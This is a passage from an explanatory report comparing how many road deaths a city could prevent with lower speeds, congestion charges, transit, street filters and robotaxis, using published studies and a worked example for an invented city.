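The first two rows use the power model with an exponent of 3, and the last two assume that deaths fall as much as injuries. Many American residential streets already have a 25 mph limit, so the English result is probably the safer guide to what signs would do there. The main advantage of signs over humps and filters is that a city can put them up everywhere at once, whereas no city is likely to put humps on every street.

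Speed measures can also affect roads that a city could never close to through traffic. The Welsh limit slowed drivers on main roads through towns, and Elvik found about 10% fewer injury crashes on main roads in the traffic-calmed areas he studied. In the invented city, a 10% cut in deaths on arterials would save 3.3 lives a year, as many as the Welsh effect would save if it applied to every residential street and collector.

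## Estimating what less driving across a whole city saves

Measures such as congestion charges can cut traffic on main roads as well as on residential streets. If people in the invented city drove 10% less and each remaining mile stayed as dangerous as before, 45 people a year would die on its roads instead of 50. But when Americans drove 11% less in 2020, deaths per mile rose by a fifth.

### Elasticity

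An elasticity is the percentage change in crashes that goes with a 1% change in traffic. For larger changes, the formula is

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (traffic after ÷ traffic before)ᵉ

where e is the elasticity. The table applies it to a 10% cut in driving and assumes that deaths change in proportion to crashes.

| Elasticity | Change in crashes | Change in crashes per vehicle-mile | Deaths prevented per year in the invented city |
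|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.1% fewer | 3.2% more | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 10.0% fewer | None | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 12.8% fewer | 3.1% fewer | 6.4 |

The estimates of added driving by robotaxis used an elasticity of 1, so a different figure would make that driving more or less harmful.

### Why one car fewer protects other people

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a car that had a green light. Only one driver is to blame, but the crash would not have happened if either of them had taken the metro. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, use this example to distinguish the average cost per driver from the amount saved when one person doesn't drive. If each car suffers damage D, the average cost is D, but the saving is 2D.

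More than 70% of American crashes involve more than one vehicle. If 70% of a typical driver's crash costs come from two-car crashes and 30% from single-car crashes, taking that driver off the road saves 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7 times the average driver's crash costs, because it also saves the other driver's costs in the two-car crashes. The elasticity is then 1.7, meaning that 1% less driving reduces total crash costs by about 1.7%. If every crash involved two cars, the elasticity would be 2. In that case, 10% less traffic would reduce crashes by about 19%, because there would be 10% fewer cars, each with 10% fewer others to hit (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

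Drivers pay roughly the average cost of accidents through their insurance, so they don't pay for the extra risk they impose on others, which economists call an externality. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated it using insurance costs and traffic density in American states from 1987 to 1995. In California, one more typical driver raised other people's total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. In North Dakota the increase was $10, too small to distinguish from zero. Taking a car off the road therefore protects others mainly where traffic is dense.

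These are insurance costs, a good part of which come from minor damage such as dented bumpers, so the result may not hold for deaths. Many deaths on urban roads come from crashes that involve only one car, such as when it hits a pedestrian or a tree. For injuries, though, the German transit strikes fit the theory. Crashes and injuries both rose by more than driving time did, with implied elasticities of about 1.2 for crashes and 1.6 for injuries.

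### Why emptier roads can be deadlier

Traffic jams cause many minor crashes but hold speeds down. If the remaining cars go faster when there is less traffic, each crash is more likely to kill. As a rough guide, the power model of speed uses an exponent of 3 for deaths on urban roads, so a 3.6% rise in average speed would cancel the reduction in deaths from 10% less traffic (0.9 × 1.036³ ≈ 1.0). On a main road where traffic averages 30 mph, that is an increase of 1.1 mph.

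Taking cars off a congested road raises speeds, as adding lanes does, but it also has the benefit of reducing the miles driven.

### Pooled estimates

*Traffic volume and crashes* (Høye and Hesjevoll, 2020) combines 521 statistical models from 118 studies that relate the number of crashes on a stretch of road to its daily traffic.

| Type of crash | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) | Effect of 10% less traffic |
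|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 8.8% fewer |
| More than one vehicle | 1.21 (1.06 to 1.36) | 12.0% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 0.55 (0.48 to 0.63) | 5.7% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) | 10.0% fewer |
| Fatal crashes | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.98) | 7.9% fewer |

Crashes between vehicles fall by more than traffic does, as the red-light example predicts, but single-vehicle crashes fall by much less. The figure for fatal crashes comes from only six models, but the elasticity was lower for fatal crashes than for injury crashes in every study that compared the two on the same roads.

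Most of these models compare different roads, and busy roads are usually better built than quiet ones. This makes heavy traffic look safer than it is, so removing cars from a given road could have a larger effect than the models estimate. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic make the same point about earlier studies. Høye and Hesjevoll left out studies that covered only intersections or only pedestrian crashes, which matter a lot in cities. The models varied so widely that a single elasticity is only a rough guide for any particular road. For a city with no better information, 0.78 is a reasonable starting point for deaths, which implies about four fewer deaths a year in the invented city for a 10% cut in driving.

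### Safety in numbers

People who stop driving may start walking or cycling, which exposes them to the remaining cars. *Safety-in-numbers* (Elvik and Goel, 2019) pooled studies of how crashes vary with the number of road users and found elasticities close to 0.40 for every group. If the number of cyclists doubles, crashes between cyclists and motor vehicles rise by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), so each cyclist's risk falls by about a third.

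In a city with 10% fewer cars and 10% more cyclists, the same figure implies that crashes between them would stay almost the same (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and 0.99 to the power of 0.4 is 0.996). The casualty count would therefore barely change, even though each cyclist's risk would fall by about 9%.

Drivers may watch for cyclists more carefully when they meet them often. But people may also cycle more where the streets are already safe, for example because a city has built cycle tracks. Almost all the studies in *Safety-in-numbers* compare different places at one time, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A city should not count on the effect unless it also makes cycling safer in other ways.

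### London's congestion charge

In February 2003 London began charging £5 a day to drive in eight square miles of its centre on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6.30 p.m. Taxis, buses, motorcycles and bicycles were exempt. *Traffic accidents and the London congestion charge* (Green, Heywood and Navarro Paniagua, 2016) compared monthly crashes in the zone with those in Britain's 20 largest cities outside London from 2000 to 2009.

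Before the charge, the zone had 111 crashes a month that involved a charged vehicle during charging hours. Afterwards it had about 40 fewer a month than expected from the trend in the other cities, a fall of about 35%. When the researchers weighted the cities to match central London's earlier record more closely, the fall was 28 crashes a month, or about 25%. They repeated the calculation as if each of the other cities had introduced the charge instead. The largest effect they found this way was less than a third of London's, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

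Traffic in the zone fell by 14%, from 582 million to 500 million vehicle-miles a year, and crashes per mile fell by about 22%. Green and colleagues attribute about 370 fewer crashes a year to less driving and another 500 to the lower crash rate per mile. The implied elasticity of crashes with respect to traffic is about 2.6, which is more than any mix of one-car and two-car crashes can produce, so something else must have helped. One factor was a change in the mix of traffic, as car miles fell by 34% in the first year while miles by taxis, buses, bicycles and motorcycles rose. London also spent most of the revenue on public transport and some of it on road safety.

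Another possibility is that the charge put off the most dangerous drivers. The researchers think this unlikely, because the drivers who left would have needed a crash rate about three times that of those who stayed.

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 25%, or 43 a year, and fatal crashes fell by 35%. The fall in fatal crashes amounts to only about four a year, but it is in the same direction. The charge does not seem to have shifted crashes to other places or times, since crashes within four kilometres of the zone fell by 10% to 12%, and crashes in the zone also fell in the evenings and at weekends. Crashes involving cyclists rose until the end of 2005 and then fell below their earlier level. Cycling in the zone had grown by 66%, so the risk per mile fell.

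Low speeds are part of the reason London's result was so good. Before the charge, traffic in central London averaged 8.6 mph. The charge cut the time lost to congestion by nearly 30%, which would have raised the average to only about 10 mph, a speed at which a car rarely kills a pedestrian.

### New York's congestion charge

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Congestion Relief Zone Results After Year One Suggest Notable Road Safety Benefits*, the charging zone averaged 549 crashes a month in the year before the charge and 496 in the six months after. In a comparison zone, the monthly average fell from 502 to 492. Relative to the comparison zone, crashes in the charging zone fell by about 8%.

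Vehicle entries to the zone fell by 11%, so the elasticity is about 0.7 if entries are a fair measure of miles driven. Crashes that injured or killed someone fell less clearly than minor ones. Christopher Morrison, the study's senior author, thinks faster traffic may partly explain this. London's streets were slower to begin with, and European cities often combine a charge with traffic calming.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge and spends the revenue on transit, reported 14% fewer crashes and 15% fewer injuries in the zone after six months than a year earlier. MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), which covers the whole first year, gives smaller reductions of 7% and 8%. If crashes were spread evenly over the year, there was almost no reduction in the second half.

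These official comparisons also don't account for changes in the rest of the city. Road deaths across New York fell by 19% in 2025, to the lowest number on record, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. Serious injuries fell more inside the zone than citywide, but IIHS considers it unclear how much of that came from the charge and how much from other city measures, such as speed cameras. The best evidence so far is therefore the comparison with the control zone, which suggests a modest fall in crashes but leaves the effect on deaths unknown.

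### Changes in fuel price

Fuel prices affect how much people drive across a whole country, and they usually change for reasons unrelated to road safety. Grabowski and Morrisey (2004) studied monthly road deaths in 48 American states from 1983 to 2000 and found that a 10% fall in the price of petrol was associated with a 2.3% rise in deaths. The link was strongest among young drivers. Burke and Nishitateno (2015) compared 144 countries and estimated that a 10% rise in the price cuts road deaths by 3% to 6%.

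Driving responds weakly to price. Small and Van Dender (2007) estimated that a 10% rise in the fuel cost per mile cuts American driving by about 0.5% within a year and by 2.2% in the long run, so a fuel tax would have to raise prices a great deal to cut a city's traffic by 10%. Deaths seem to change at least in proportion to driving, and perhaps by more. The likely reason for a larger change is that young people have less money and higher crash rates, so the miles that expensive fuel removes are more dangerous than average. People may also drive more slowly to save fuel.

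### 2020 in the United States

The pandemic is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that less driving saves lives. NHTSA's figures in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Crashes in 2020* (Stewart, 2022) can be split into the three factors of the identity.

| | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-miles | 3,262 billion | 2,904 billion | −11% |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.76 million | 5.25 million | −22% |
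| Crashes per million vehicle-miles | 2.07 | 1.81 | −13% |
| Deaths per 1,000 crashes | 5.4 | 7.4 | +37% |
| Deaths | 36,355 | 38,824 | +6.8% |

Crashes fell about twice as much as driving, much as the theory of two-car crashes predicts, and 17% fewer people were injured. But there was one death for every 135 crashes, compared with one for every 186 the year before. Part of that change came from having fewer traffic jams, which cause many harmless crashes, so the average crash became more serious. The total number of deaths also rose, however, and a drop in harmless crashes cannot explain that.

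Deaths fell in March and April, but were back to their usual level in May and well above it from June, when Americans were still driving less than in 2019.

### Other countries in 2020

*Did the COVID-19 pandemic influence traffic fatalities in 2020?* (Wegman and Katrakazas, 2021) found that road deaths in 2020 across 24 countries, not including the United States, were 17.3% below the average for 2017 to 2019. Deaths fell in all of them except Switzerland. Data from a larger group of countries show that deaths did not fall in Ireland or the United States either. The table uses the countries' own estimates of distance driven, with the American change measured against 2019 alone.

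| Country | Distance driven | Deaths | Deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | −20% | −18% | +3% |
| France | −17% | −23% | −7% |
| Netherlands | −16% | −6% | +12% |
| Germany | −11% | −14% | −4% |
| Japan | −8% | −18% | −11% |
| Sweden | −8% | −23% | −17% |
| United States | −11% | +7% | +21% |

Deaths in most of the 24 countries had already been falling by about 2.5% a year, so around five percentage points of a typical fall would probably have happened anyway. Deaths in Britain and France still fell by much more than they would have on the earlier trend.

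During the pandemic, speeds rose on every type of road in Britain, especially on motorways and early on. Deaths per mile went up slightly, but total deaths still fell by nearly a fifth. Faster traffic on emptier roads can therefore offset part of the benefit of less driving. The American increase needs a further explanation.

### Why American deaths rose

The evidence that speed played a part is strongest in California. *Decline in Traffic Congestion Increased Crash Severity in the Wake of COVID-19* (2023) used records of crashes, speeds and traffic on the state's highways. Driving fell by about 22% and crashes by about 48%, according to Brenneis's summary, *In California speed made crashes more deadly during the pandemic* (2022). But severe crashes rose by 25% in urban areas that used to be congested, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *In the wake of COVID-19, traffic congestion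 dropped but crash severity soared*. Higher speeds offset some or all of the reduction in deaths that less driving would have brought, and the effect was largest in the counties with the worst congestion before the pandemic.

Nationally, deaths in crashes that involved speeding rose by 17%. But emptier roads cannot be the whole reason. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring clubs, told Streetsblog USA (2024) that deaths rose most late at night and in the early morning, when congestion had never slowed drivers much. Deaths also stayed high after traffic returned. The foundation's *Traffic Safety Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports 16,771 (17%) more deaths from May 2020 to December 2022 than a forecast based on data from 2010 to 2019.

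Seat belts and alcohol fit the pattern at night better. Deaths of people not wearing seat belts and deaths in crashes with a drunk driver each rose by 14% in 2020. Tefft found that people not wearing a belt accounted for almost the entire increase among vehicle occupants. Not wearing a belt raises the chance of dying in a crash, which is the factor that rose in 2020, rather than the chance of crashing. The percentages cannot be added together, because the same driver can be drunk, speeding and unbelted.

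The mix of drivers also changed. *Solving A Puzzle*, Carey's account of an AAA Foundation survey, reports that most people drove less, but a small group drove more, and high-risk young men made up a larger share of that group. The number of drivers aged 65 or over in fatal crashes fell by 9.8%. Fatal crashes involving drivers with valid licences, and those in the middle of the day, followed their earlier trends, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

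The mix of drivers can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose risky drivers cover a tenth of all miles and have five times the death rate of everyone else. If the others drive 20% less and the risky drivers drive 50% more, total driving falls by 13% but deaths rise by 5%, even though nobody drives worse. A 50% increase is a large assumption, so a change in the mix probably accounts for only part of the American rise. People who kept driving probably also behaved worse.

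The evidence suggests that higher speeds were the main reason crashes became more severe on roads that used to be congested, and that risky driving was the main reason deaths rose at night and stayed high. A city should expect a congestion charge to raise speeds but not to increase risky driving, because a charge doesn't close offices and schools or keep cautious people at home while reckless ones go out.

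### When less traffic is enough

Less traffic should reduce deaths by itself where the remaining drivers can't go much faster, such as in dense centres with frequent junctions, like London's, and on streets with humps or narrow lanes. The same should hold on roads that were never congested, because drivers there already choose their own speed and having fewer cars around changes it little.

Wide urban arterials that are congested for much of the day are different because queues keep speeds down. Caltrans, California's transport department, is still studying whether less congestion on historically busy roads raises the risk of severe crashes. Until there is an answer, a city that cuts traffic should also plan to control speeds on these roads. It could use cameras, retime the signals, or give the space that cars no longer need to buses and cyclists.

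Under the power model, the effect of a 10% fall in traffic on an arterial averaging 30 mph depends on how speeds change. Deaths fall by less than 1% if the average speed rises by 1 mph, by 10% if it stays the same, and by about 19% if it drops by 1 mph. In the invented city, where about 33 of the 50 deaths happen on arterials, the difference between the best and worst of these cases is about six deaths a year.

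Policies also differ in which miles they remove. A weekday charge mostly removes daytime trips, many of them by sober commuters, whereas higher fuel prices remove more of young people's driving. Neither does much to reduce late-night drunk driving, which is among the most dangerous driving in the city.

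## Putting the options on one scale: a worked example for a city

This example uses an invented city of one million people with 100 road deaths a year, twice as many as the city in the earlier examples and slightly below the American average of about 108 per million. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, 100 deaths correspond to about 9.1 billion miles of driving a year. If the deaths follow the urban American pattern, 65 happen on arterials, 21 on collectors and local streets, and 14 on interstates.

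### The assumptions

Each option has a low, a middle and a high estimate. The low estimate combines the cautious values of every input and the high estimate combines the favourable ones, so the true figure is unlikely to be as extreme as either.

The robotaxi rows use the formula for self-driving cars, with shares of driving of 5%, 10% and 30%. The low case assumes no cut in deaths per mile and 80% more miles, the increase if every trip replaces a private car trip and the fleet drives the same share of its miles empty as Waymo's did in California in late 2025. The middle case assumes a two-thirds cut in deaths per mile and 60% more miles, the increase found in the chauffeur experiment. The high case assumes an 80% cut and 40% more miles. All three cases leave out robotaxi trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or on foot.

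The transit option moves 5% of car travel to buses or trains. The saving is the reduction in deaths from 5% fewer car miles, minus the deaths the new service adds. An extra bus with an average load has about 44% of a car's death rate per passenger-mile, and urban rail or a bus with about 20 people aboard has about 13%. The low case assumes buses with average loads and traffic that speeds up by half a mile per hour on the emptier roads. The middle case assumes rail or buses with about 20 people aboard, and that deaths fall by 0.78% for each 1% drop in traffic (an elasticity of 0.78). The high case assumes that the new riders fill empty seats on existing services and that deaths fall in proportion to traffic.

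The city closes half of its residential streets to through traffic, and half of the 21 deaths occur on those streets. The middle case uses the 37% reduction in deaths and serious injuries that Furlong and colleagues found in London, and the high case uses the 69% fall in casualties in Waltham Forest. The low case assumes a 20% reduction on the closed streets and an 8% rise on boundary roads, which is the top of the London range. It also assumes that half of the arterials are boundary roads.

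Lower speeds apply to the whole city. In the low case, deaths fall by 10% on collectors and local streets, close to the 9% fall in casualties in New York's 20 mph slow zones, and do not change elsewhere. In the middle case, deaths fall by 20% on those streets and 5% on arterials, which needs arterial traffic to slow by about half a mile per hour. The 20% matches the Welsh result relative to England, using figures from Senedd Research. *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK* (Kokka, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall in casualties of about the same size, although the changes in speed and traffic there predicted only about 10%. In the high case, deaths fall by 42% on collectors and local streets and 10% on arterials. The 42% is the fall in casualties in London's zones with humps reported in *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in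 London* (Grundy and colleagues). The reduction there was larger for deaths and serious injuries than for minor injuries, so 42% is a reasonable high figure for deaths.

Charges cut driving by 10%. The middle case uses the elasticity of 0.78, and in the high case, deaths fall in proportion to driving. In the low case, average speed rises from 30 to 31 mph, which raises deaths per mile by 10.3% under the power model.

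### The yearly saving

The table gives deaths prevented per year once each option is fully in place. A minus sign means more deaths.

| Option | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, 5% of driving | 5 × (1 − 1.8) = −4.0 | 5 × (1 − 1.6 × 1/3) = 2.3 | 5 × (1 − 1.4 × 0.2) = 3.6 |
| Robotaxis, 10% of driving | 10 × (1 − 1.8) = −8.0 | 10 × (1 − 1.6 × 1/3) = 4.7 | 10 × (1 − 1.4 × 0.2) = 7.2 |
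| Robotaxis, 30% of driving | 30 × (1 − 1.8) = −24.0 | 30 × (1 − 1.6 × 1/3) = 14.0 | 30 × (1 − 1.4 × 0.2) = 21.6 |
| 5% of car travel moved to transit | 100 × (1 − 0.95 × 1.051) − 5 × 0.44 = −2.0 | 100 × (1 − 0.95^0.78) − 5 × 0.13 = 3.3 | 100 × (1 − 0.95) = 5.0 |
| No through traffic on half of residential streets | 10.5 × 0.20 − 32.5 × 0.08 = −0.5 | 10.5 × 0.37 = 3.9 | 10.5 × 0.69 = 7.2 |
| Lower speeds citywide | 21 × 0.10 = 2.1 | 21 × 0.20 + 65 × 0.05 = 7.5 | 21 × 0.42 + 65 × 0.10 = 15.3 |
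| 10% less driving through charges | 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 1.103) = 0.7 | 100 × (1 − 0.9^0.78) = 7.9 | 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10.0 |

In the middle column, robotaxis rank first if they do 30% of driving and last if they do 5%. Charges and lower speeds are almost level, with a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either. The low robotaxi figure at 30% assumes no safety advantage. It is not a realistic forecast, because a fleet that size would then be in dozens of fatal crashes a year, and the city would notice long before the fleet grew so large.

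Two different policies can cut road deaths by almost the same amount. If robotaxis replace 10% of driving, with 80% fewer deaths per mile and 40% more miles than the driving they replace, deaths fall by 7.2%. If charges cut driving by 10% at an elasticity of 0.7, about what the New York results from Columbia Mailman School of Public Health imply for all crashes, deaths fall by 7.1%. However, total traffic rises by 4% with the robotaxis and falls by 10% with the charges.

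The options also differ greatly in how much effort they would take. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, doing 10% of this city's driving would take about 29,000 cars in the middle case, seven times Waymo's nationwide fleet in October 2026. Moving 5% of car travel to transit would add about 127 five-mile trips per resident per year, while American cities count as having heavy transit use if they average more than 50 trips in total. London covered 4% of its minor streets with filters in nine years, and the example assumes this city covers half. A citywide 10% cut in driving is also ambitious. New York's charge cut entries by 11%, but only into about eight square miles, and a fuel tax would have to raise the price per mile by more than half to cut driving by 10%.

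### Ten-year totals

An option that would prevent more deaths per year at full size can still prevent fewer over a decade if it takes longer to reach that size. Suppose an option grows steadily and reaches full size in year ten. Over the decade it gives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 years' worth of its full yearly saving. An option completed in three equal yearly steps gives 1/3 + 2/3 + 8 = 9 years' worth. If the slower option instead doubles in size every year until year ten, as new technologies sometimes do, it gives only about two years' worth.

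| Option (middle estimates) | Full yearly saving | Growth | Deaths prevented in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, 10% of driving | 4.7 | Steady to year ten | 26 |
| Robotaxis, 30% of driving | 14.0 | Steady to year ten | 77 |
| Robotaxis, 30% of driving | 14.0 | Doubling every year to year ten | 28 |
| No through traffic on half of residential streets | 3.9 | Steady to year ten | 21 |
| Lower speeds citywide | 7.5 | Complete in year three | 67 |
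| Charges | 7.9 | Complete in year three | 71 |

At 30% of driving, robotaxis prevent almost twice as many deaths per year as lower speeds. But if the fleet doubles every year, from about 170 cars in the first year to about 87,000 in the last, robotaxis prevent fewer than half as many deaths as lower speeds over the decade. Doubling every year is fast for one city, though Waymo plans to expand its national fleet even faster.

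Which option prevents more deaths depends on how many years the city counts. If the doubling fleet stays at 30% after year ten, it overtakes lower speeds in total deaths prevented around year 16. A council planning for one election term could therefore correctly favour lower speeds, while a transport agency planning for 30 years could correctly favour robotaxis. The city can also do both, lowering speeds now and admitting robotaxis as they arrive.

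### Combining options

Traffic engineers describe a measure by its crash modification factor, the share of crashes that remain after it. A measure that prevents 20% of crashes has a factor of 0.8. To combine measures, the American *Highway Safety Manual* multiplies the factors:

crashes after = crashes before × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

Adding the reductions from two measures overstates their combined effect because the second can only prevent crashes that the first has not. If each measure prevents 60% of crashes, adding gives 120%, which is impossible. Multiplying the shares of crashes that remain (40% × 40%) leaves 16%, a reduction of 84%.

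Adding the middle estimates for all five options, with robotaxis at 10%, gives 27.3 fewer deaths in the city. Multiplying the remaining risks instead gives 0.953 × 0.967 × 0.961 × 0.925 × 0.921 = 0.754, or about 25 fewer deaths. The gap between the two methods grows with the size of the effects. With the high estimates and robotaxis at 30%, adding gives 59 fewer deaths and multiplying gives 47.

Multiplying the factors is only right if the measures work independently. Gross and Hamidi (2011), in *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs*, advise listing the types of crash each measure is meant to prevent. Where the lists overlap, multiplying will probably still overstate the benefit. Their example is street lighting and brighter road markings, which both address crashes at night. Gross and Hamidi also warn against applying a factor for one type of crash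 to all crashes.

Filters and lower speeds overlap in this way, because both act on the same residential streets. Added together, they prevent 11.4 deaths. The more careful method works out each group of roads separately:

| Roads | Deaths before | Remaining share | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential streets with filters | 10.5 | 0.63 × 0.80 | 5.3 |
| Other collectors and local streets | 10.5 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
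| Arterials | 65 | 0.95 | 61.8 |
| Interstates | 14 | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| All roads | 100 | | 89.4 |

That gives 10.6 deaths prevented. Even this may be too many, since filters remove drivers cutting through in a hurry, whom a lower limit would have slowed most. American states dealt with this problem in different ways, according to a 2003 survey that Gross and Hamidi reproduce. South Carolina counted only the most effective measure, which would give 7.5 here. Alabama counted that measure in full and half of the second, which would give about 9.4.

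Some pairs of measures prevent more deaths together than multiplying their separate effects predicts. A charge that lets traffic speed up by 1 mph prevents 0.7 deaths, and lower speeds alone prevent 7.5. But if the speed measures also stop traffic from speeding up, the charge prevents its full 7.9, and the pair prevents about 14.8. TxDOT's *Applying Multiple CMFs*, from the Texas transport department's manual, also warns that combining factors can overestimate or underestimate the effect.

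Other pairs compete, such as robotaxis and transit, which partly draw on the same riders. Transit trips fell by about 70% among the households with chauffeurs, so a city that counts on both should not assume that each will reach its full size.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2025) recommends combining no more than two or three factors, so the five-option total above is a rough guide at best. Gross and Hamidi also found no method for calculating a confidence interval for a combination of factors.

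### What each option costs

The cost per death or serious injury prevented puts cheap and expensive measures on the same scale. The table uses British costs over 20 years, without discounting later savings.

| Measure | Cost | Deaths and serious injuries prevented over 20 years | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering on 100 high-risk main roads in England | £195 million | 2,700 (forecast) | £72,000 |
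| A wider programme of high-return road schemes | £2.5 billion | 17,000 (forecast) | £147,000 |
| Welsh 20 mph limit | £32 million | 1,490 (if the first 18 months are typical) | £21,000 |
| Filters on half of the invented city's residential streets | £14 million to £56 million | 780 (middle estimate) | £18,000 to £72,000 |

The figures for English main roads come from *England’s Safer Roads Fund forecast to deliver £1.25bn in injury prevention benefits*, published by the road-assessment charity iRAP, and *Saving Lives on Local Roads*, a Road Safety Foundation report on the programme. They are forecasts based on the design of the roads, as it is too early to measure the effect on casualties. The foundation's *Driving Change* (2024) puts the cost per casualty prevented about twice as high for the wider programme. That would be expected if the first programme dealt with the worst roads, so a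 city should not assume that later schemes will prevent casualties as cheaply as the first.

The cost of the Welsh limit is from the Welsh Government's *Introducing 20mph speed limits*. The casualty count is from Herald.Wales' *Two years of 20mph sees over 1,000 fewer casualties*, which reports 14 deaths and 98 serious injuries avoided in the first 18 months. That estimate comes from campaigners for the limit and is based on a comparison with the year before, so it includes any general improvement as part of the limit's effect. If only half the reduction came from the limit, the cost doubles to about £43,000, which is still low.

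The row for filters uses London prices of £28 to £35 per resident for the emergency schemes of 2020 and about £112 for better-equipped ones. It also assumes that deaths make up a tenth of all deaths and serious injuries, about the same share as in the American crash data.

All of these costs are below the £271,003 at which the British government values preventing one serious injury, according to Hayward, and far below its £2.4 million for a death. Applying these values to the Welsh casualty figures gives a saving of about £51 million a year. That exceeds the cost of introducing the limit, but is only a little over half of the £92 million a year that researchers had predicted.

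None of this includes drivers' time, which may be the largest cost of lower speeds. If each resident of the invented city loses one minute a day and an hour is worth £10, the city loses about £61 million a year. Preventing 7.5 deaths, the middle estimate, and about 68 serious injuries is worth about £36 million a year at the official values. The one-minute loss is a guess and could be much smaller, because junctions often determine how long a city journey takes. Claims that a lower limit "pays for itself" usually mean only that it saves more than the signs cost, without counting drivers' time.

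Humps are worth their cost only where enough people are getting hurt. *Cost benefit analysis of 20 mph zones in London* (2012) compared construction costs with the value of casualties avoided over ten years. The benefits exceeded the costs only in areas with at least 0.7 casualties a year per kilometre of road. In areas with one or more casualties a year per kilometre, the average net benefit was about £67,000, with a range from a loss of £29,000 to a gain of £138,000.

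Speed cameras cost more to run than signs. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Governor Cites Research in Speed Cameras Policy* puts the cost of a camera in New York at $140,000 to install and $30,000 a year to operate, which comes to $740,000 over 20 years. If a camera prevented one death or serious injury every two years, it would cost $74,000 per death or serious injury prevented. The page also cites research that New York's cameras improved health and saved the city money by cutting medical costs.

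Congestion charges raise money. New York's raised more than $550 million in its first year, according to CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year*. This revenue is a transfer from drivers rather than a free gain, but it means a city does not have to choose between a charge and other safety spending. IIHS's *Congestion pricing in New York City* (2026) suggests that other places use the revenue for traffic calming, which New York cannot do because state law reserves it for transit.

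Transit looks very expensive if a city counts only safety. If each new passenger-mile costs the city 50 cents, the 637 million passenger-miles in the example would cost about $320 million a year, or nearly $100 million for each of the 3.3 deaths prevented. But hardly anyone builds a metro just to prevent deaths. Most of the money pays for travel, and safety is an added benefit.

The same is true of robotaxis, except that investors and riders pay. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Saving Lives, Doctor Calls It 'A Public Health Breakthrough'* puts the self-driving equipment at $100,000 on top of the price of the car. Equipping 29,000 cars would cost $2.9 billion, or about $125 million for each death prevented in the middle case if the equipment lasts five years. The cost to the city's budget is close to zero, which is an advantage over every option except charges. The city does give up road space,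 kerb space for waiting cars, and possibly some fare income, since *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) predicts that robotaxis will compete on time and cost with suburban and rural transit that has few riders.

### The assumptions that decide the ranking

The results depend most on what happens to speeds on arterials. If traffic there speeds up by 1 mph after a charge, the number of deaths prevented falls from 7.9 to 0.7. If the speed measures don't affect arterials, they prevent 4.2 deaths instead of 7.5. If arterial traffic slowed as much as traffic on Welsh through roads did, they would prevent about 24. Wales had more to gain from its limit partly because more of the harm was on the roads the limit covered. Highways Magazine reports that 421 of the 1,014 people killed or seriously hurt on Welsh roads in 2022, or 42%, were on 30 mph roads, whereas only 21% of deaths in the invented city are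 on collectors and local streets.

The effect of robotaxis depends mostly on their share of driving. In the middle column, they overtake charges at about 17% of driving, or 49,000 cars. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* casts doubt on whether they can reach such shares. In the United States, 92% of households own a car, and the article argues that persuading households to give up their cars is much harder than persuading a few city governments to let robotaxis in.

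The cut in deaths per mile matters nearly as much. If self-driving cars replace 10% of driving and travel 60% more miles than the driving they replace, they prevent 6.8 deaths if they are 80% safer per mile but add 6.0 if they are no safer. Added driving has a smaller effect. With a two-thirds cut in deaths per mile, raising the growth in miles from 40% to 80% reduces the saving only from 5.3 deaths to 4.0. However, the saving can disappear if many of the trips come from transit or walking.

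Zipper, who argues that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, treats robotaxis as one group. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that a city decides about one company at a time and that Waymo has a long record. The reply is right on this point, so a city should use the middle or high column for Waymo and something nearer the low column for an operator that publishes no mileage.

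Robotaxis also rank higher if a city counts deaths and serious injuries together rather than deaths alone. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with deaths or serious injuries. At that rate, robotaxis doing 10% of driving would prevent 9.2% of such crashes, almost twice their 4.7% reduction in deaths.

### Common errors and which way they push

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Treating a robotaxi's empty miles as if they replaced human driving | Too high for robotaxis |
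| Comparing every reported robotaxi contact with police-reported crashes | Too low for robotaxis |
| Applying Waymo's record to another company | Probably too high for that company |
| Counting only the deaths of passengers | Too high for transit |
| Assuming that every new passenger used to drive | Too high for transit and robotaxis |
| Choosing streets after an unusually bad year and comparing with that year | Too high for street measures |
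| Applying the effect on treated streets to the whole city | Too high for street measures |
| Leaving out boundary roads | Too high for filters if traffic moves there; too low if main roads also become safer |
| Ignoring faster traffic on emptier roads | Too high for charges and transit |
| Counting the full saving from the first year | Too high for whatever grows slowly |
| Adding percentages | Too high for packages |

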